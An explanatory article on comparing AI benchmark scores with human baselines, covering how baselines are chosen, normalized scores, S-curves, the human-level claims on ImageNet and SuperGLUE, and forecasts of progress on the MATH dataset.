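# AI Benchmark Scores Compared with Human Performance: Rates of Progress and Absolute Levels

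## Scores, human baselines and rates of progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run different AI systems on the same tasks to compare them, and companies and governments draw on the scores when they decide whether to deploy a system or how to regulate it. Many benchmark reports also give a score for people, which readers use to judge how AI compares with people now and how fast it is improving. The two can differ sharply, since a system that fails most of a test may be the latest in a series that improves every few months. When a system beats the published human score, that score may come from only a few hurried volunteers.

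*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU. It consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students gathered from practice exams and other free sources. Each question has four options, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored 43.9% when the prompt included a few sample questions with their answers, and only about 37.7% without them. A score like this is a level, meaning the score a system reaches at a given date. It depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

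The rate of progress is how fast the best score, or a measure built from scores, changes over time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the later MMLU results of OpenAI's models: 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores rose by about 14 points a year up to 2023 and by about 2 points a year after that. Analysts usually fit a line to the running record, which is the best score any model has reached by each date. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One of its fits corrects for this by drawing a straight line between successive records.

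Rates of progress can be measured in units other than points. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives both a level and a rate for cybersecurity. The best models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The length of cybersecurity task that models could finish unaided, measured in human working time, was doubling about every eight months.

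### Whom the human baseline describes

A human baseline is the measured or estimated performance of a particular group of people on the same tasks as the model, and it depends heavily on which group is chosen. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues reported 34.5% for crowd workers, people hired online for small paid tasks, and 89.8% for experts. They estimated the expert figure without testing experts, using 95th-percentile scores from the original exams and educated guesses where they had no data. In 2020 GPT-3 scored above the crowd workers but far below the expert estimate.

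| Group | What a higher AI score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | The system does these tasks better than a typical person | Whether it matches anyone with training |
| Crowd workers | The system does better than quick paid labour on the same items | How well careful or better-paid people would do |
| Specialists | The system answers the field's test questions better than a typical practitioner | Whether it could do the practitioner's job |
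| A panel | The system beats the pooled answers of several people | How a single member compares, if the system falls short of the panel |
| The best individual | No known person does better on this task | Performance on any other task |

Human baselines vary widely with the expertise of the people tested. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a 2026 blog post, groups published baselines by expertise and places people and AI models on one scale of estimated capability. Average humans, including crowd workers, score 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. The estimated gap between domain experts and top performers is as large as the gap between average humans and domain experts. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 2.81, between a single expert and a committee. These estimates apply only to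 technical and scientific tests, because the post excludes benchmarks on which people and AI models find different things hard.

Human baselines from panels are particularly confusing because the answers can be pooled in several ways. FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that run from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight teams of strong students and specialists had four and a half hours for 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which is above the team average but well below the pooled figure. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because none of the eight teams had specialists in all four of the advanced fields that the problems covered. The pooled figure favors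 the humans, because it gives them eight attempts at each problem and the model one. Epoch AI put the human score on these problems somewhere between 20% and 30%.

Test conditions also affect human scores. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people under controlled conditions on items from ten benchmarks made up of questions about images. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models that answered the same items, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second. Benchmark reports rarely give enough detail to tell which conditions a human baseline reflects. Of the 101 reports that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people tested.

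*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under the standard, developers should give the human result with a measure of its uncertainty and list any important differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another reference point.

### The normalized score

A raw percentage can mislead, because a system that guesses at random on four-option questions still gets about 25%. The normalized score removes the guessing and sets the human baseline to 1:

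normalized score = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

For GPT-3 on MMLU, with the expert estimate as the human figure, this gives

(43.9 − 25) / (89.8 − 25) = 18.9 / 64.8 ≈ 0.29.

GPT-3 had covered a little under a third of the distance from guessing to the expert estimate. A score of 0 means no better than chance, 1 means level with the baseline, and a negative score means worse than chance. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), has the best-known chart of AI against human performance. The chart simply divides the best model's score by the human baseline, without subtracting chance. By that method, GPT-3 would be at 49% of the expert level and a random guesser at 28%.

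Neither method corrects for a poor choice of baseline. With the crowd workers' 34.5% in the formula, GPT-3's normalized score is 1.99, or twice human level. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found a wider gap between human baselines in video games. Rainbow, then one of the strongest game-playing programs, had a median normalized score of about 200% across the Atari games, or twice human level by the usual baseline. That baseline was modest, and on the same scale the median human world record was about 4,400%. When Toromanoff and colleagues used the world records as the baseline instead, Rainbow's median dropped to about 4%, and it beat the record in only two games.

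The comparison with humans was clearer in chess than in language research, because IBM's Deep Blue played the champion Garry Kasparov. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complain that language researchers often estimate "the human baseline" vaguely and treat it as a settled standard.

These disputes are one reason to trust the rate of progress more than the level. On a single test, changing the human baseline multiplies every model's normalized score by the same factor. When experts replace crowd workers, GPT-3's score falls from 1.99 to 0.29, and GPT-4's falls in the same proportion, from 6.46 to 0.95. Whichever baseline is used, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about eleven times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. But comparing gains this way assumes that a point is worth the same at both ends of the scale, which is usually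 not true.

### The S-curve

Scores have a bottom and a top, while ability has no obvious limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate the two with a logistic function, whose graph is a flattened S:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steep the curve is. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scores below assume that α is 1 and ability rises in equal steps.

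| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

The model improves by the same amount each time. Someone who watches only the score sees slow progress, then a surge, then a slowdown.

The steepness depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. With α at 2 instead of 1, the climb from 12% to 88% takes two steps of ability instead of four. Epoch AI, which fits such curves to real results, notes that a steep benchmark is likely to saturate quickly and that a shallow one can distinguish between a wider range of models. On four-option questions the curve starts at 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep it below 100%.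 The highest score attainable in practice is called the benchmark's ceiling.

A low score alone therefore doesn't reveal how soon models will do well on a test. Suppose a model scores 5% on the test in the table. If ability rises by one step a year, a model will solve half the tasks in three years. At a tenth of that speed, it will take thirty. Extending the early trend in a straight line can also mislead. If the score rose from 5% to 12% in a year, a straight line would reach 50% after roughly five more years, but the curve reaches it in two. At the very bottom there is no trend to extend because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so models can improve a great deal before the score rises.

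The flat top of the curve is also ambiguous. Models may have stopped improving, or the benchmark may have almost no questions left for them to gain. On MMLU, the yearly gain in points after 2023 was about a seventh of the earlier gain. The slowdown is milder when the same scores are converted back into ability using the logistic formula with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. The later rate is then a little under a quarter of the earlier one. With a ceiling of 93%, which is roughly Lee's estimate because some questions contain errors, the later rate is more than two-fifths of the earlier one.

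The logistic curve is an assumption too. Ho and colleagues defend it by pointing out that real scores roughly follow an S-shape over time and as developers use more computing power. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is more sceptical. It argues that most benchmarks mix different kinds of tasks, and that the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. A jump of 20 points on FrontierMath means 60 more problems solved, but the same jump could come from a broad gain in mathematical ability or from a single new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. On this view, scores can rank models roughly, but slopes and sudden jumps mean little unless the scale has natural units. The objection seems right about individual jumps. It has less force against a long rise across many unrelated tests, although the essay doubts that benchmarks are independent enough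 for their distortions to cancel out. The reliability of capability indexes, which estimate one number for each model from many benchmarks, depends on whether those distortions do cancel out.

A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models that have reached or passed the human baseline, provided their scores differ measurably. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but may still be far below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined showed saturation.

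Readers comparing AI and human scores need to ask whether the people and the AI took the same test on fair terms, and whether the rate of progress so far predicts future scores. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because of a fault in the test, tools or prompt, which is called a spurious failure. Eventually, a test can no longer distinguish between the best models, whatever their scores.

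## Human-level claims on ImageNet and SuperGLUE

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition systems. From 2010 its organizers ran a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, such as "red fox" and "water bottle". Each photograph had one official label, and a program could guess five categories. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label. The winning teams cut it from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

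### One annotator's error rate

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) measured how well people do on the same task. Annotators used a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of categories, with 13 sample pictures for each, and picked five categories. Untrained people often missed the right category because they didn't know it was on the list, so the comparison relied on two annotators who had practised.

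The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same photographs. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of these mistakes came from overlooking the right category.

The well-known human error rate for ImageNet is the first annotator's 5.1%. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who competed against an early image recognition network, recalls "a lot of learning about dog breeds" and being jokingly called the "reference human for ImageNet". *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) dates the first claims that a program had beaten people to early 2015, citing a paper by Kaiming He and colleagues with "Surpassing human-level performance" in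 its title.

A model with an error rate just below 5.1% had beaten one well-prepared person, and perhaps not even that. The annotator labelled 1,500 photographs, so sampling error alone means their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%, but the two people had ten guesses between them for each photograph and GoogLeNet had five.

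The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. Difficulty telling similar animals apart, including more than 120 kinds of dog, caused 37% of the annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects caused about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. A person and a program with the same error rate could therefore have quite different abilities.

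### Measuring people and models again

Shankar and colleagues first changed the scoring so that each person or program gets one guess, which counts if it matches any right answer. Scoring one guess against a single official label penalizes a program for naming the screen in a photograph labeled "desk", while allowing five guesses lets it name all five turtle categories for any turtle. To identify the right answers, three of the researchers reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 photographs and marked each one right or wrong. They found more than one right answer for 18.2% of the original ImageNet photographs.

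Five of the paper's authors then took the test. They practised on a pool of 3,000 photographs, wrote a 400-page labelling guide, and consulted a dog-show judge on hard cases. Each labelled 2,000 photographs over four weeks, which typically took about 36 hours. Half the photographs came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the paper's authors had collected for an earlier study by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

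| Percent correct | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9–97.3 | 91.1–96.7 | 97.0–99.1 | 96.7–99.8 |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50, an older network | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

All five people scored 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015, when the first superhuman claims appeared. By 2020 the best model beat two of the five on the original photographs. It lost to all five on ImageNetV2, where its score fell by 5.9 points while each person's changed by one point or less. On inanimate objects, even the weakest of the five beat the best model.

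Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and invalid for another. A written intelligence test, for example, is not valid for a dog. The drop on ImageNetV2 suggests that a human-level score on ImageNet has a similar problem. A person who scores 95% on ImageNet would score about 95% on a new set of similar photographs, but a model with the same score would do worse.

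Some features of the study favored the people. The same small group wrote the guide, decided which answers were right, and then took the test. Shankar and colleagues had the three who had reviewed the photographs stay away from them for six months, and the other two had never seen them. Those two also beat the best model on the original photographs, one of them by only 0.2 points. But all five were researchers who had agreed among themselves on the borders between categories, so they were not typical people.

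By 2022 the best models had roughly caught up with the best of the five people on the original photographs, scoring above 97% when multiple right answers were allowed. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining errors and found that nearly half were acceptable answers. Others were mistakes that any human reviewer could see.

### The GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines

GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, averages the scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated human performance by hiring crowd workers. Each worker read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue, but this was a weak filter because they could look at the answers and change their own. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for practice and $17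 for the real items. On most tasks, Nangia and Bowman sampled 500 test items, collected five workers' answers to each, and used the majority answer as the human answer.

This gave a human average of 87.1. The best system on May 24, 2019 scored 83.9, up from 70.0 when the benchmark came out. Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate, and the grammar task supports that description. Their workers scored 66.4 on it, while linguistics doctoral students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

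The comparison was also uneven because the workers had far fewer examples to learn from. For the task of recognizing questions with the same meaning, they had 20, while BERT, a leading language model of the time, had 364,000. BERT beat them by more than 12 points on one of the task's two measures. The labels followed conventions that brief instructions could hardly convey. For example, "How do you know if you're in love?" and "How can you know if you're in love or just attracted to someone?" counted as the same question. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 500 or 1,000 examples, it scored below the workers on this task.

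Models passed the human baseline on GLUE within weeks. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) put the best score at 88.4 in early July 2019. One task, identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, had looked especially hard. In May, no system on the leaderboard beat the 65.1 that comes from always giving the most common answer, while crowd workers scored 95.9. Wang and colleagues reported a machine score of 90.4 that summer, after researchers found a way to generate more training examples, so the gap in May was a poor predictor of how long the task would stay hard.

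Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE as a harder successor to GLUE. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and BERT could not, and chose eight. Their best BERT system averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. They took four of the human scores from earlier papers and hired crowd workers for the rest. Declerck and colleagues, who traced the origin of each figure, report that these workers earned $23.75 an hour, practised on 30 examples, and had to score at or above the median on them.

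Microsoft's single DeBERTa model passed the human average on December 29, 2020, with a score of 89.9. A combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 on January 6, 2021, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). The table gives the single model's results, averaging the two measures where a task has two.

| Task | Source of the human score | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions on a passage | Majority of five crowd workers, 100 items | 89.0 | 90.4 |
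| CB: whether a text commits its speaker to a claim | Majority of five crowd workers, 100 items | 97.4 | 96.1 |
| COPA: causes and effects | Majority of five crowd workers, 100 items | 100 | 96.8 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | Majority of five crowd workers, 146 items | 100 | 95.9 |
| RTE: whether one text implies another | Nangia and Bowman's workers, 500 items | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| ReCoRD: missing names in news stories | Crowd workers at about $3.60 an hour, 10,000 items | 91.5 | 94.3 |
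| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | Majority of four native speakers, 166 items | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | Average of individual scores, 300 items | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 89.9 |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that exceeding the human average on SuperGLUE did not mean exceeding human scores on every task. DeBERTa trailed people on five of the eight tasks. It leads in the average only because of MultiRC, the task with the lowest human score. Without MultiRC, people average 93.1 and DeBERTa averages 91.9.

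The comparison with humans also depends on how the scores are averaged. SuperGLUE includes two diagnostic sets that do not count toward the official score, and DeBERTa did worse than people on both. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) divides each of the model's scores by the human score and includes the diagnostic sets in the average. By this measure, DeBERTa scored about 99% of the human level.

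### Different items and faulty labels

Declerck and colleagues object that people and models usually answered different sets of questions. Models took the whole test, but on seven of ten tasks, counting the two diagnostic sets, people answered only a sample of 3% to 40% of the items.

A small random sample doesn't favor humans or models, but it makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, the human score of 89.0 has a margin of error of about 6 points in each direction because it is based on 100 items, and DeBERTa's lead is only 1.4 points. Since the overall score averages eight tasks, sampling error on BoolQ alone could move the human average by almost 0.8 points, which is more than the overall lead of either version of DeBERTa.

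The other inconsistencies probably did lower some human scores. WiC used individual scores, although five workers who vote usually do better than one who works alone. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced human scores on ReCoRD, and they could not find a pay rate for MultiRC. SQuAD, a reading test, scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so a person could lose points just for choosing a slightly different phrase.

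Wrong labels lower human scores more than model scores if the models have learned the labelers' habits. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect. In CB, the correct answer can often be predicted from whether a phrase from the first text reappears word for word in the second. A model can learn that shortcut from the training examples, while a person who reads carefully may get the item wrong.

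Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. On three of the six, most people disagreed with the official answer. Six hand-picked items can't show how common such disagreement is, but they do show that some items have no clear right answer. Declerck and colleagues say the evidence doesn't settle whether people are still ahead.

ImageNet's labels are much worse than its makers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong labels in 1,500 test photographs, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reviewed the validation photographs, on which most researchers now report scores. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the photographs had more than one valid label. Stricter class definitions and closer checking probably account for part of the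 difference.

Harder tests can have even more label errors, because researchers often build them from photographs that models get wrong, and some of those "wrong" answers are correct answers to mislabeled photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong.

### Certifying a model that may be better than its labels

When people write a benchmark's labels, a model loses points for correctly identifying something they missed, so its measured accuracy is its agreement with people. This had become a practical problem on ImageNet by 2020. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), human raters accepted the predictions of leading models almost as often as the official labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* describes a new round of human labelling in which the official labels were no longer the best predictors of what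 people chose.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to compare people and models when nobody knows the true answers. The method calculates the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the average annotator's maximum, the model is more accurate.

The maximum for people comes from how often they agree. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time. If one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, both are right on at least 81% of items, and whenever both are right they agree. So they must agree at least 81% of the time. Reasoning backwards, annotators who agree on 81% of items can be right on at most 90% of them on average:

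average annotator's accuracy ≤ U = √(average agreement between annotators)

The minimum for the model is its agreement with the combined human label, usually the majority vote:

model's accuracy ≥ L = share of items on which the model matches the combined label

When the combined label is right, the model matches it only if the model is also right, so the model's agreement with the labels can differ from its true accuracy only on items where the label is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that on those items the model gives the true answer at least as often as it gives the wrong label, which means its total agreement can't exceed its true accuracy.

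Both quantities come from a limited number of items, N, so the method leaves a margin for chance. It sets aside an allowance *t* for error in the annotators' agreement and an allowance *s* for error in the model's, subject to L − *s* = √(U² + *t*). The confidence that the model beats the average annotator is then at least

1 − exp(−2N*t*²) − exp(−2N*s*²).

Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, with 10,000 test items and five annotators per item. Pairs of annotators agreed about 77% of the time, which limits the average annotator's accuracy to roughly 87.9%. The language model SemBERT matched the annotators' combined label on 91.9% of items, and the reported confidence that it beat the average annotator was above 99.9%.

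The 87.9% limit is an approximation that works best when the annotators are about equally good. The strict formula also counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which raises the limit to 90.4% and lowers the confidence to about 70%. The results are weaker still on a smaller sentiment test with 1,821 items, where the best model scored above even the strict limit, but the confidence was only 62% with the looser one.

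The assumption about shared mistakes is harder to defend. It held when Xu and colleagues tested it on pictures of colored shapes, where they knew the right answers. But the models in that test learned from computer-generated pictures, so they had little chance to pick up human errors. Language models that learn from thousands of human labels may well repeat the labelers' mistakes, as the CB shortcut suggests. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some trustworthy labels to test the assumption on each new task.

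This kind of certificate also compares the model with the average individual annotator. It doesn't show that the model beats a specialist or the majority vote of five annotators, and most SuperGLUE human baselines used majority votes.

### A rough baseline as a marker

The weaknesses of these early baselines are common in later work. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines in evaluations of large general-purpose models, using a checklist that covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. It concludes that existing methods are too loose, and too poorly documented, to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Good reporting alone would help readers interpret a baseline. Because Nangia and Bowman published their workers' instructions, pay and entry threshold, readers can tell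 that the score of 87.1 came from briefly trained crowd workers, but they can't work out as much about the people behind the MultiRC score.

The usual reply is that a rough baseline can still be useful. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE had room for progress, and their baseline of 87.1 was precise enough to show that it had little. A careful study with specialists would have taken longer, and models were improving so fast that the result might have been out of date by publication.

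The faster scores rise, the less precise a human baseline needs to be. Between late May and early July 2019, the best GLUE score rose by 4.5 points. At that rate, a baseline 3 points too low would make models appear to pass people about a month before they did. The error might be larger if progress slowed near the top of the scale, but it would hardly matter for most purposes.

The date when AI became "human-level" at recognizing ImageNet photographs varies by years depending on which person is used for comparison, and more than one date is defensible. The best entries of 2013 already had a lower error than the second annotator's 12.0%, and models reached the first annotator's 5.1% in early 2015. Under the fairer scoring in Shankar and colleagues' study, the best of the five people tested was still ahead of the models in 2020. On ImageNetV2, the best model of 2020 had not caught up with even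 the weakest of the five.

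## Forecasting from a low score on the MATH dataset

The disputes over ImageNet and SuperGLUE concerned models that had nearly matched human performance. On MATH, a dataset of competition math problems released in 2021, the best model at first solved about 7% of the problems, and researchers could only guess how many years it would take for models to solve most of them.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics contests, with 5,000 set aside for testing. One of the simpler problems is to find how many different pairs of marbles a person can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles (the answer is 7). Difficulty runs from level 1, typical of the first questions in a contest for younger students, to level 5, typical of the AIME, an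 exam for the strongest contestants. Each problem has one final answer in a fixed format, which a program compares with the key. Guesses are almost never right because the problems are not multiple choice.

The best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that had first been trained on millions of mathematics exercises. The largest GPT-3 model, more than a hundred times the size, scored 5.2% without that extra training. GPT-2 solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of those at level 5. When it had to write out a solution before answering, its score fell to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake caused errors in the later steps.

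Six university students also tried 20 of the problems, with an hour to work and no calculators. One who dislikes mathematics got 8 right, and the others got 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two top scorers had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lost points only through arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues offered these scores as a rough guide. With only 20 problems, a score of 18 could reflect a true success rate from about 68% to 99%.

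### The projection of 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to score 40%. They assumed that multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor always adds the same number of points. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, 15 times its size, scored 6.9%. That is a gain of about 1.28 points for every tenfold increase in size. The remaining 33.1 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases:

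1.5 × 10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35 parameters

If the scaling trend continued, no one could build a model large enough to score well on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that strong results would then require new algorithms from the wider research community.

A straight line forecasts poorly from scores near the bottom of an S-curve, but this was not the main problem. Even after converting the two scores to ability with the logistic formula, the same trend reaches 40% only at about 10^19 parameters. That is some 20 million times the size of the model that passed 50% the following year.

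### Steinhardt's forecasters

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of AI progress in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
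|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, note that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. For later years, the forecasters predicted 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

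Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, four years later. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) concluded that most people, including Steinhardt, had significantly underestimated the rate of progress.

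The size of the miss was also partly luck. The 50.3% result came out on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The best published score before it was 6.9%, so if the paper had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

### From Minerva to reasoning models

The result came from Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. They kept the formulas on those pages intact, which web page cleaning often strips out. They included four worked examples in the prompt so that the model would reason step by step before answering. They also had the model solve each problem many times and took its most common answer, which helps because wrong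 answers tend to differ from one another.

| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical training | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues were roughly right that size alone would not be enough. The first column shows that making PaLM more than 60 times larger added only about 7 points. The smallest Minerva, with voting, scored nearly three times as high as the largest PaLM. But their projection could not be used to predict when models would do well, because it assumed that methods would stay the same. The new methods arrived within 16 months and included writing out solutions, which had lowered GPT-2's score.

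The published record was also below what existing models could achieve. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a general-purpose OpenAI model, under the same conditions, it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the record.

By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) attributes the largest share of the gain, about 8 points, to training the model on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, and another 5 points to the model's size. These are Steinhardt's guesses, since OpenAI published few details about GPT-4.

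Reasoning models took the score close to 100%. Developers train these models to reason at length before answering by rewarding them when the final answer is right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems. The Olympiad medalist scored 90%, and Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025. DeepSeek also used R1's solutions to train much smaller models. One of them, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84.9% on MATH-500 in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). It is the same size as the GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% in 2021.

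### The argument for rates over levels

The history of MATH is a good example of why many readers give more weight to the rate of progress than to the level. Their argument has three premises:

1. A level dates quickly.
2. A level depends on how hard the designer made the test.
3. A trend carries information about the next model, which a single score does not.

If all three are true, anyone who wants to know what AI will soon be able to do should look at the rate first.

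Benchmark scores can rise quickly. The record on MATH rose by 43 points in 16 months, and Stanford HAI reports a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A designer could also make the same model look strong or weak by choosing different contest problems. The small DeepSeek model scored 84.9% on MATH-500 but only 22.3% on the 2025 AIME.

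The third premise matters most for forecasting. Suppose people score 80% on a test. One series of AI models is at 20% and gains 20 points a year, while another is at 60% and gains 5. The time each needs to reach the human score is

(80 − 20) / 20 = 3 years and (80 − 60) / 5 = 4 years.

The first series overtakes the second after two years and eight months, when both are at about 73%. It also reaches the human score first, although the starting levels alone would suggest the opposite. The order stays the same after allowing for the S-curve. If ability, instead of the score, rises at a steady pace from the first year on, the first series reaches the human score in about 2.8 years and the second in about 4.6.

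But the faster series reaches the target score first only if it averages more than 15 points a year. If its gains fall to 10 points a year after the first year, it takes five years and reaches the target last.

The argument has two other limits. The second premise applies to rates as well, because the designer's choice of tasks also determines how many points a given improvement adds to the score. The argument is also only about the future. A teacher who wants a model to check homework now needs to know whether it gets 50% or 97% of the answers right, not how quickly it reached that score.

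### When past progress predicts the next score

The forecasters of 2021 also had past results to go on, but their forecast for MATH was still far too low. The MATH results came from a single paper a few months old, which compared models of different sizes at one moment, so they didn't show how fast researchers were finding better methods. A record of successive models over several years does show this, because each new model uses the methods its developers have found by then. MMLU had a slightly longer record, with results from 2020, and the forecast for it was about 10 points too low, compared with 38 for MATH.

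A year later, Steinhardt made another forecast from two dated MATH scores. The record had risen by roughly 2.9 points a month between them, and extending that pace gave 85.1% for June 2023. Steinhardt thought this was too high because progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a large first gain. Assuming 60% of the earlier pace lowered the estimate to 71%.

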